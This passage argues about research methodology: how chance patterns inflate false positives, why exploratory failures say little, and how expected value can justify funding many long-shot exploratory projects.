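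Later validation does need fresh data. If a researcher looks at 20 patterns that are all due to chance, and each has a 5 per cent chance of seeming significant, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Testing that pattern again on the same data will only repeat the false result. On new data it has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so exploration followed by a single proper test can be as rigorous as a study planned from the start.

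These replies show how to limit the time spent on exploration and how to check what it finds, but they don't make its failures informative. When two weeks of exploration turn up nothing, the researcher has learned that two weeks weren't enough for one person to find something, which is compatible with almost any view of the problem. A time limit can be a very good way to decide when to stop, but reaching it is weak evidence about the idea.

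Navaie's code makes a similar distinction. For exploratory work, it requires only that researchers label their conjectures, keep a simple record of what they are unsure about and disclose conflicts of interest. They must also register a plan and report null results once people use an empirical claim to steer research agendas. Researchers who promise that their project will redirect the field if it fails are planning to make that kind of claim, so they can't also ask to be held to the exploratory standard.

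Exploratory research can be justified by a small chance of a large success. Suppose an open-ended project costs 1 and has a 2 per cent chance of a discovery worth 100. Its expected gain is $0.02\times100-1=1$, even if nobody learns anything from the other 98 per cent of cases. A funder could sensibly back 50 such projects, with a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and accept that nearly all of them will produce little to report. Researchers who can't say in advance what failure would look like can ask for money on these terms, but they can't reasonably claim that failure would be informative too.
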